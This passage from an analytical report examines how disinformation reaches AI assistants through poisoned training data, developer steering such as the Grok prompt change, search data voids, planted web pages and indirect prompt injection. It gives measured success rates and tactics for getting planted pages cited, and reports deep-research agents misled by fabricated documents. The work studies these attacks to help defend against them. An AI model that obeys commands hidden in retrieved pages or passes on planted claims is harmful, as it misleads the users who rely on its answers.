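Poisoning through the web requires both a crawl that collects text anyone can post and a training process that lets the planted text take effect. Defenders of the web-gap position can argue that the first requirement makes poisoning a weakness of the web. The calculation by Graf and colleagues partly supports them, because it depends entirely on websites, crawlers and filters, and an attack that fails there never reaches the model. But this explains only how the text arrives. A search engine that indexed Souly's 250 documents would gain 250 useless pages, whereas a model trained on them breaks down whenever the trigger appears.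 Developers also choose their own filters and fine-tuning, so two companies that start from the same crawl can end up with models that differ in how badly the poison affects them.

### Steering by the developer

A developer can change a model's answers without planting anything on the web. Rescorla therefore lists model providers as a source of risk separate from the websites that supply training data, and concludes that using a model means trusting its provider.

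The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok provided them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* describes a similar answer to a question about how often HBO had changed its name. xAI said that somebody had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports the company's statement that the change was unauthorised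 and bypassed the normal review.

This is close to an ideal test, because the web was almost the same before and after 3:15 and, on xAI's account, only the instructions had changed. The fault was therefore in the assistant rather than the trained network, and another model given the same instructions might have behaved the same way. Users noticed within hours because the steering was so clumsy. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, they might have taken much longer to notice.

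Chinese chatbots are a less clear-cut case but probably a more important one, because their slant is lasting. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. They put ten false claims to each chatbot in English and Mandarin. Chinese state media and other pro-China sources had spread these claims in the first seven months of 2025, including one that Taiwan's president has a Chinese identity card. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers in each language, or three per chatbot for each claim.

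| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 40% | 42% |
| Gave no answer | 20% | 25% |
| Debunked the claim | 40% | 33% |

The 60% failure rate in the title includes non-answers. A chatbot that refuses to answer leaves a false claim uncorrected but does not spread it. Lin and Sadeghi also found that about half of the answers in each language advanced China's official position, whether or not they repeated the claim. When asked about the identity card, four of the five chatbots answered that Taiwan is part of China, without confirming that the card exists.

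Lin and Sadeghi conclude from the similar results in both languages that the slant is built into the Chinese chatbots. By contrast, when NewsGuard tested ten Western chatbots and DeepSeek in both languages, it found more false claims in Mandarin and attributed this largely to the sources available in each language. This is consistent with developers shaping the Chinese chatbots' answers and the web causing much of the difference between languages in the Western ones.

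However, the 2025 audit tested whole products, each with its own filters and perhaps its own search, so it could not isolate the model's effect. It also gave the ten Western chatbots only two of the ten claims. All the chatbots debunked the claim about the identity card, and only Meta AI repeated the other, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, made a fairer comparison by testing seven Chinese and ten Western chatbots on the same ten false claims. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24%. According to Mediaweek, the Chinese chatbots declined to answer in 24% of cases and the Western ones in 0.5%. If every refusal counted as a failure and there were no other non-answers, the Chinese chatbots repeated a false claim about 29% of the time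 and the Western ones 23.5%, so most of the gap comes from refusals. A smaller gap remains when refusals are excluded, with the Chinese chatbots repeating the claim in 38% of their answers and the Western ones in 24%.

Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o without search, which better isolates the effect of the model itself. Both companies can train on the same public web, so DeepSeek's far more favourable answers about China must come largely from the data each company selected and what it did to the model afterwards. This comparison and the Grok episode are the clearest evidence that developers can steer a model's answers, a weakness that does not come from the web.

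It is harder to say how much of the slant is deliberate. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of four open-weight models and Russian disinformation, found that fine-tuning shifted their answers, but that the nominal cultural origin of the fine-tuning mattered less than the make-up of the corpus, the languages it covered and the format of the question. A Chinese developer that trained on more Chinese text would probably get a more pro-China model without intending to. The refusals are better evidence of intent, since training on news articles alone is unlikely to make a model decline a question about Taiwan.

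## Search indexing and data voids

A planted page can also reach readers through a search index, without entering any training corpus. In a data void, it competes with few reliable pages. People exploited such gaps in ordinary search for years before assistants could search the web.

### How data voids arise

The term "data void" comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates it with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, directory and property services that generate a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the name, so the engines also had little evidence about which results people found useful. Anyone who wrote new pages using the name and adapted them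 slightly to rank higher could fairly easily get them onto the first page. Most searchers would look no further, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told users when there was too little information. Their designers wanted them to return results, however poor.

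Golebiewski and boyd expanded their report in October 2019 and described five types of void.

| Type | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Searches for a name surge before reliable reports exist | After the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people posted that the left-wing Antifa movement was responsible |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase or give it a new meaning, fill the web with pages about it, then push it into the news | "Crisis actors", as a name for survivors and parents after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting |
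| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term before the public stops searching for it | "Social justice", where newer pages mocking "social justice warriors" displaced those by activists and institutions |
| Fragmented concepts | Different words for one subject lead to different pages | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of pages |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sites do not address a loaded or offensive question | "Did the Holocaust happen?", which returned pages by Holocaust deniers |

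News coverage can make a void worse. The Assembly Fellowship (2020) explains that "crisis actors" originally meant people who played victims in emergency training, until conspiracy theorists applied the phrase to real victims. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN interviewed a student about the theory so that he could deny it. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), other outlets then took up the phrase, and people who searched for it found pages that conspiracy theorists had been building up for years. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, Newsweek reported that far-right media were blaming Antifa, but search engines cut its headline short, so that it seemed to state the accusation as fact.

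Data voids may also have contributed to violence. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and had "never been the same since that day". Almost no websites outside white supremacist circles used that phrase, and the first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens. Roof's account of his motives may not be reliable, but Golebiewski and boyd also found that the first page of results for the phrase was very poor.

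Search engines can deal with outdated terms and problematic queries more easily than with new terms or breaking news, according to the 2019 report. An engine can rank good pages higher only if someone has written them. Removing the bad pages achieves little, because new ones can take their place.

In 2004, search consultants competed to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not previously appeared on the web. They lost to Anil Dash, a blogger who wrote a single post and asked his readers to link to it. His blog already had a good standing with Google, which counted for more than the consultants' technical tricks. The post was still the top result 15 years later.

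### Searching to check false news

Guides to spotting false news often tell people to search for a story before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five US experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false ones.

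| Experiment | Comparison | Age of the articles | Increase in the share rating a false article as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people who were not | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 |
| 4 | The same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 |
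| 5 | People required to search and people who were not | Up to 72 hours | 10.7 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one rejected it after searching. The third experiment used the same articles months later, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and the effect was almost as large.

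In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Searching increased false belief among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, as rated by NewsGuard, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the idea that data voids caused the effect. But the researchers did not assign the search results at random, so people who saw worse results may have differed in other ways.

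Search results depended heavily on the wording of the query. About 9% of the queries were the headline or web address of the false article. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among queries that mentioned famine, 63% of those that included the word "engineered" returned at least one unreliable site, while none of those without it did. Reliable publications had no reason to use the phrase, so it led searchers to sites that did.

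Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Looking something up may therefore make people more inclined to believe it, whatever they find. This probably isn't the full explanation, because in the COVID-19 experiment searching had a clear effect on belief in false articles but not in true ones.

Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They may have found good rebuttals, which were often missing for the new articles that Aslett and colleagues used, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

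### How common voids are, and whether Google warns about them

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries from social media, where people often tell others what to search for. They ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 and looked for a banner that Google had introduced to warn that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

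The banner appeared for 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. When the researchers repeated the affected queries every few hours, about 3% of those with a banner had lost it by the next search. It never appeared when a query restricted the results to a single website, even one as unreliable as Infowars.

Google seems to have dropped the banner in August 2024 without solving the problem, since the average quality of the results barely changed. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise results that resembled those with banners, and it classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of all results pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as had carried the banner. A simpler count, based only on the average quality of the websites, gave between 0.63% and 0.83%. Such voids are therefore uncommon even among queries that people promote on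 social media, which probably return worse results than the queries most people type.

By then Google was also writing its own answers above its search results. In May 2024 one of these AI Overviews was ridiculed for its response to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google blamed a data void in its *AI Overviews* post that month. Practically nobody had asked the question before, and one of the only pages that addressed it was satire republished by a geological software company. Google said its other search features also struggle when there is little good information, but it acknowledged that it needed to handle satire better. A better model might have recognised the joke, so the answer resulted from both a lack of good information and a system that treated satire as fact.

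In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain deliberately created a similar gap. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he published a page on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, a subject with no measurable search interest. ChatGPT and Gemini then presented him as a talented hot dog eater, though one success does not show how often the trick works.

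### Fifty-six invented voids

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planted page gets into an assistant's answers. They invented 56 claims that nothing on the web addressed, covering all five of Golebiewski and boyd's types of data void. For breaking news, one claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. One strategic new term was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are switched off. They revived an old term, "heart balm actions", which were lawsuits over emotional harm, as a form of emotional security claim for pregnant women. "Dual proof login shielding" was a fragment of two-factor authentication. The loaded questions included why governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

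The researchers used ChatGPT to write a page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, in the style of a professional publication. They included invented details, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato" who studied aircraft colours, so they could recognise the material in an answer. They chose claims that would do little harm if a stranger found them, and took the pages down afterwards.

They published the pages at three levels of visibility:

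- 20 on a website more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically
- 21 on new GitHub Pages sites, which the researchers submitted to Google by hand
- 15 on new GitHub Pages sites, which they left for search engines to discover

Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within 48 hours. Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, about every claim, which produced 504 answers (56 claims × 3 assistants × 3 tones). Because answers vary from day to day, the team had repeated the questions daily until more than 80% of the results for each assistant matched the previous run.

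Before publishing anything, they had asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to a real concept in the other six, adding unsupported statements in three of those. So ChatGPT usually handled an empty void well, but had difficulty once the void contained one bad page.

### What got a page into an answer

The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. The assistants cited it in 144 answers, used its content without citing it in five, and listed it as a source without using it in seven. It never appeared in the 135 answers about pages the researchers had not submitted, and it appeared in 42.3% of the rest.

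Visibility had by far the strongest effect. Pages on the old website appeared in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for submitted pages on new sites. Like Dash's blog in 2004, the old website had a standing that the new sites lacked. But it also differed from them in age, incoming links, hosting and the way Google indexed it, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. The comparison between the two groups of new sites is easier to interpret, because the main difference was whether anyone had submitted them. However, the two groups contained different claims, and search engines might eventually have discovered the unsubmitted pages.

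Google limits how many pages one domain can submit for indexing, but this is not much of an obstacle to a propagandist. The researchers got around it by using three domains. Established websites are harder to acquire in large numbers. The planted pages did not need to be on known propaganda sites, so a list of such sites would not have excluded them.

Marketers have begun to adapt pages for AI answers as they once did for search rankings, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Guerra and colleagues put 282 difficult research questions to ChatGPT to test 15 page features. A page that used technical terms accurately had 2.3 times the odds of being retrieved, after adjusting for the other features, and a page with statistics near the top had 2.1 times the odds. Links to outside sources also helped. Fluent prose was associated with less retrieval and fewer citations.

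They then gave 46 of the planted pages five of the helpful features and left all five out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. With only ten pages in the smaller group, they could not exclude a modest effect, but their analysis ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds. Such features probably matter most when a page has competitors, and a page in a data void has hardly any.

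The type of void did matter. Planted pages worked best for breaking news and worst for loaded questions about conspiracies, perhaps because those questions made the assistants more cautious. Even on the old website, success varied greatly by claim. All nine answers about green jackets as political branding at a summit in New Delhi cited the planted page, but none of the nine about the 5G towers did.

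The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to an excited question, 31% to a neutral one and 28% to a sceptical one, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to the neutral question, the figure rose from 31% to 39%. People who have picked up more of a propagandist's vocabulary may therefore be more likely to get the propagandist's page, as the searchers who typed "engineered famine" did.

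### From the index to an answer without a warning

These results supply real numbers for part of the probability chain. The 41 pages on the old website and the submitted new sites were all in Google's index, and the assistants gave 369 answers about them. Of these, 149 cited or used the planted page, and 109 of the 149 gave no warning:

149/369 × 109/149 = 0.404 × 0.732 = 0.295

29.5% of the answers passed on planted content without a warning. Even a phrase such as "not an official source" near the citation counted as a warning.

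The 0.404 figure combines retrieving the page and using it, because the researchers could not see everything the assistants fetched. The page appeared in 156 answers, so the assistants must have retrieved it at least that many times, and they used its content in 149 of those answers. A retrieved page therefore had at most a 96% chance of being used, and the chance may be much lower if the assistants often fetched the page and ignored it.

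If 40% of readers who saw a claim without a warning believed it, as in the invented example at the start, 118 readers in 1,000 would be misled, compared with 49 in the invented data void. But Guerra and colleagues did not test human readers, so the share who would believe the claim is a guess.

The tone of the question affected warnings more than whether the page appeared. When the assistants used the page, they added a warning to 18 of 44 answers to sceptical questions (41%), but to only 8 of 50 answers to neutral ones (16%). Among all answers about the more visible pages, 34% of those to neutral questions passed on planted content without a warning, compared with 21% of those to sceptical questions. By this measure, a sceptical question reduced the problem by more than a third, although Guerra and colleagues conclude that they cannot offer users a simple way to protect themselves.

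### Whether the choice of assistant matters

Guerra and colleagues found no evidence that the choice of model had a large effect on success. The averages were close, but there were large differences between the products, so the finding gives less support than it first seems to for the view that the weakness lies in the web.

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page appeared: old website | 78.3% | 38.4% | 51.7% |
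| Page appeared: new sites, submitted | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% |
| Page appeared: new sites, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Page appeared: all answers | 33.3% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Warned, when the answer used the page | 18% | 33% | 31% |

A page on the old website was about twice as likely to appear in Gemini's answers as in ChatGPT's, but a page on the submitted new sites was three times as likely to appear in ChatGPT's. The published statistical analysis could not detect this reversal because it estimated a single effect for each assistant across all levels of visibility. Each underlying percentage comes from only 20 or 21 pages, with three similar questions about each. Even if each page counts as one observation, a rough calculation suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

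Which assistant was most vulnerable therefore depended on the age of the website hosting the planted page. A propagandist with an old website would have had the most success against Gemini, and one with a new website would have had the most success against ChatGPT.

This does not prove that the models themselves differ. Gemini searched Google, while the researchers could not determine which search engines ChatGPT used. If Gemini's model were simply more likely to accept false claims, its rate should have been higher on both kinds of site. Differences in indexing and ranking explain the reversal more naturally, although a model might also favor established websites. According to the Prindle Institute, a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory found much more disinformation in Bing's ordinary search results than in Google's and attributed this partly to how the two engines handle data voids.

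The warnings are better evidence of a difference in the models or their instructions, because an assistant writes them after retrieving a page. Gemini warned readers about half as often as the others, a difference that the researchers' analysis did detect. As a result, Gemini passed on planted content without a warning in 37% of its answers about the more visible pages, compared with 27% for Sonar Pro and 24% for ChatGPT. This comparison is still imperfect because the assistants did not all use the same pages. The researchers would have had to give each model the same search results to isolate its effect.

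### Readers who already know the term

All the questions assumed that the user had already heard the claim. For example, Guerra and colleagues studied questions like whether Ulvexa, a fictional supplement, is safe for children, not broader ones about which supplements are safe. The 29.5% figure therefore applies to people who have encountered an invented term and ask about it, but does not measure how many people do.

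Propagandists can create a data void by circulating a distinctive name that has little written about it online. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military denied it. Sadeghi writes that the name had previously been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Anyone checking the claim would naturally have searched for that name, and at least two chatbots repeated the story. Researchers disagree about how far data voids also explain why assistants cite the Pravda network.

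The invented claims were harmless, which also limits what the results can predict. Assistants may be more careful about a war or an election than about red aeroplanes, and real events attract competing coverage. The one claim the researchers tied to a heavily reported story, the Epstein case, succeeded in only one of nine answers. On the other hand, they published one page per claim, while a real campaign could publish hundreds that seem to confirm one another.

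Guerra and colleagues did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so their results do not measure the marginal risk of assistants over search. Google had indexed the more visible planted pages, and little else matched the invented terms, so a list of links would probably have included many of those pages. If 40% of searchers opened the planted page and 30% of those believed it, 12% would be misled, close to the 11.8% estimated for the assistants. Search would mislead about half as many people as the assistants if only 20% opened the page, and about twice as many if 80% did.

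## How a model weighs and obeys the text it retrieves

A model that receives a bad page can ignore it or warn the reader about it, but it may instead carry out a command on the page or accept a false claim as evidence. Models may not believe things as people do, so "credulity" here means only that the model's answer follows the page.

### Why a page can act as a command

An assistant puts its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. The developer can mark where a web page begins and ends, but the marks are also tokens, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the text between them only as information. The model may therefore treat a command hidden in the Orlesk page as if the developer had written it.

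The programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection in September 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that commands can also reach an assistant through material it fetches, without the user's knowledge. This indirect form matters most for disinformation because the propagandist controls only the page the assistant reads.

Developers may never fully fix prompt injection, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's command apart from whatever the user typed, so the database can never run the user's text. A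 language model has no such separation between commands and other text. Developers can train it to put their instructions first, label outside text or search for suspicious phrases, and these measures make attacks harder. But there are endless ways to word a command, so no list of forbidden phrases will catch them all.

David C therefore advises developers to limit the damage. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers should not have access to powerful tools at the same time. This protects files and bank accounts better than it protects readers from falsehoods, because an assistant can spread the Orlesk story just by writing an answer.

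Willison (2025) argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough, because parameterised queries work every time if developers use them correctly. His argument is strongest for databases, where a single successful attack can expose everything. The harm from disinformation depends more on how many readers it misleads, so a defence that stopped a random 99% of injections would prevent most of it. But attackers can try different wordings on a public assistant until one works, and the page containing it may then mislead everyone whose question retrieves it.

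In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Google now also treats it as search spam. ForkLog reports that Google was already detecting indirect prompt injection in April, and in May the company stated that its spam policies cover AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Sites that hide instructions for Google's AI may now drop in the search rankings or disappear from them. This remedy works through Google's index and does not fix the weakness in the model, so it protects only assistants that use Google's results.

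### What makes a page convincing

A false page can lead a model to a wrong answer without a hidden command if the model finds the page convincing. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4, yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. With each question they supplied two passages from real websites that supported opposite answers, and recorded which passage the model's answer matched.

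A passage's relevance to the question had the most influence on the models' answers. The answers agreed with a passage more often when the researchers added an opening line to state that it was about the question, even though the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone neutral had little effect or even made agreement less likely. The models received no web addresses or publication dates, so they had little basis for assessing the publisher. All five models are also now far out of date.

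Relevance still matters in newer models. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage lowered accuracy for every model and task, by 12 to 43 percentage points. An irrelevant false passage changed it by at most 6 points, with one exception. The style of the relevant passage had little effect, changing the odds of an error by at most about a third.

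Style had a larger effect on "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions, and added some of them to the material the agents could search. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion. The share of misled reports rose from zero without planted documents to 54.7% with one.

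The next table shows how the results varied with the apparent source when there were three planted documents. The documents in the first three rows imitated research papers, and those in the last four came from supposedly high-authority institutions.

| Apparent source | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
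| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The studies may disagree about style because Wan and colleagues edited features within a passage, while Zhu and colleagues changed the whole type of document. Stylistic cues may also have more influence on an agent writing a long report, because it has many sources to choose from. In any case, a preference for papers over social media posts offers little protection from propagandists, who can easily imitate a research paper.

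In the invented probability chain at the start, a model had a 0.15 chance of using a retrieved claim and then giving no warning. The 54.7% figure covers roughly the same two steps and is more than three times as high. But Zhu and colleagues wrote the documents specifically for the task, so they were probably more relevant than most propaganda would be.

### Prestige and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from a different fictional source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

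Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all the models favoured it over the government's. When they instead named two social media users above a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government's. The models were therefore responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it. The number of people should matter more, because it is harder to find an independent witness than to copy a page. The Pravda network would benefit if several copies of a story reached the model together.

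The researchers then fine-tuned one of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The tables and their sources stayed the same, so the vulnerability is specific to the model. The models tested were fairly small and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so larger ones that reason may do better.

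Increasing the number of documents from one to three doubled the share of Gemini Deep Research reports that endorsed the false conclusion, from 27% to 54%. For the open-source research agents, the share rose only from 54.7% to 61.0%, then fell slightly with five documents. Flooding the web may therefore work better against some products than others, even after the model has retrieved the pages.

### One false page among many accurate ones

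A credulous model might still give the right answer if it had enough accurate pages. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* by building four miniature internets about invented people, laws and companies, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The models could run unlimited searches and were told to be sceptical and compare sources. In half the trials, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results and left everything else in place.

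| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article on top | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

One question asked for the maximum penalty under a fictional law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study and called the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read that article, stopped searching and gave the wrong answer with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 search and reading tool calls when the false article was present and 6.45 when it was not, so the contradiction hardly increased its searching.

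This result is hard for the web-gap position to explain, because the accurate pages existed, the search tool could find them, and the models still failed. But OpenAI has since replaced all four models, and the planted article was tailored to each question.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models trusted the article because it ranked first, but they did not test it at lower ranks. Zhu and colleagues varied the position of planted documents and found that it made almost no difference. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. A low rank can keep a page from reaching a model, but it seems to offer little protection once the page is among the results.

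Timing mattered far more. The agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The agents may have relied less on the early documents because they went on to find other evidence, whereas they had no chance to check the late ones.

The models were capable of making those checks. Before the experiment, five models with web search had classified every planted document as false, including the three that later powered the open-source agents. A model can therefore reject a document when asked to check it, yet rely on the same document when asked to write a report. The software around the model also matters. With the same three models, 67% of DeerFlow's reports and 55% of WebThinker's endorsed the false conclusion, perhaps because WebThinker condenses what it finds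 and discards some of it.

### The hot dog page

Thomas Germain's February 2026 page about hot dog-eating journalists is a less controlled test, on products that people actually use. According to Futurism, Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the page's claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The assistants sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, but they seemed to stop after Germain added a line saying it was "not satire", which any satirist or liar could do.

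Claude may have succeeded because its model read the page and rejected it, or because its search never found the page.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from him by publishing a page that ranked her first, but the AI tool still named him. He thinks his claim had an advantage because other pages had mentioned it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article debunking the claim helped keep it in the tool's answers, much as news coverage once spread the phrase "crisis actors".

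Germain invented a second ranking, of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of his fictional officers. Other people use similar methods for profit. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the BBC found such tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance.

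### Loaded questions

The user's wording could also lead an assistant to worse sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, three as a "fact-checker" who wanted to know whether the claim was true and three as a "claim believer" who wanted confirmation. The table shows the share of cited sources with low credibility, excluding unrated sites.

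| | Fact-checker | Claim believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |

The effect was small at most. The margins of error overlap even for GPT-4o, which showed the largest difference. This may be because fact-checkers had already written about all of the claims, and about 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. Loaded wording probably matters more in a data void, as the searches for "engineered famine" suggest. The tone of a question may also have more effect on how the model treats a page than on which pages it finds. Guerra and colleagues found that sceptical questions produced far more warnings, but the planted page appeared only slightly less often.

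The low percentages understate how often a reader would encounter a bad source. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited an average of six, and 3.5% of its conversations included one. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on them.

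GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. Low-credibility sites made up 0.4% of its sources in those conversations and 2.2% in the rest. Because GPT-5 selected the mode automatically, the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions.

### Answering without knowing

A model could decline to answer when its evidence is poor, but models differ widely in how often they do. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice when two tables disagreed and neither had a source. The average probability models gave this option ranged from 0.2% to 59.4%, and was 20% or less for nine of the 13 models.

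OLMo-2 32B was among the lowest, at 0.2%, and Qwen2.5 32B was the highest. The two models are about the same size and received the same questions, so the gap probably comes from how their developers trained them. Naming a source for each table changed the figures only slightly for most models.

A model that doesn't guess when it lacks information may still rely on a planted page, because the page seems to supply the missing answer. ChatGPT denied most of the claims that Guerra and colleagues tested before publishing their pages, but it relied on many of the pages once they were online.

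Conflicting evidence does not reliably make models less confident. In Shah and Ozgur's miniature internets, the models' stated confidence stayed high when the false article misled them, so readers could not have used that confidence to spot the error.

### Whether people and search engines make the same mistakes

Defenders of the web-gap position can reply that people and ranking algorithms are easy to fool too, and the evidence on repetition supports them. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it just once before, even when the source is unreliable. Schuster and colleagues see a parallel to this illusory truth effect in their models. But the models differed from people in how they judged sources. People in studies found sources more credible if they had academic titles, and men more credible than women, whereas the models gave titles little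 weight and slightly favoured women.

Models favor relevance, which makes them more like search engines than people. One of the edits that Wan and colleagues tested was keyword stuffing, an old trick for raising a page's search ranking. Because models and search engines share this preference, a model is a poor second check on search results. If the search engine picks pages that closely match the question, and the model relies on them for the same reason, a misleading page that gets past the search engine will often get past the model too. A reader who judges pages by who wrote them could catch some of these mistakes.

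Shah and Ozgur made the most direct comparison with people by giving human participants 50 of their questions and the same search tool. The false article reduced the participants' accuracy from 98% to 93%, a far smaller drop than for any of the four models in the table. But the participants saw each question twice, once with the false article and once without, so some may have remembered the right answer. They also knew that the world was invented and that some articles might be false, so they were probably more careful than most people are online. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching made ordinary people more likely to believe false news.

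Prompt injection is the clearest case of a weakness that language models add to search, and it has no real human equivalent. A reader who noticed a line telling AI systems to confirm the ambulance story would probably become suspicious of the whole page, and a traditional ranking algorithm would not follow the instruction.

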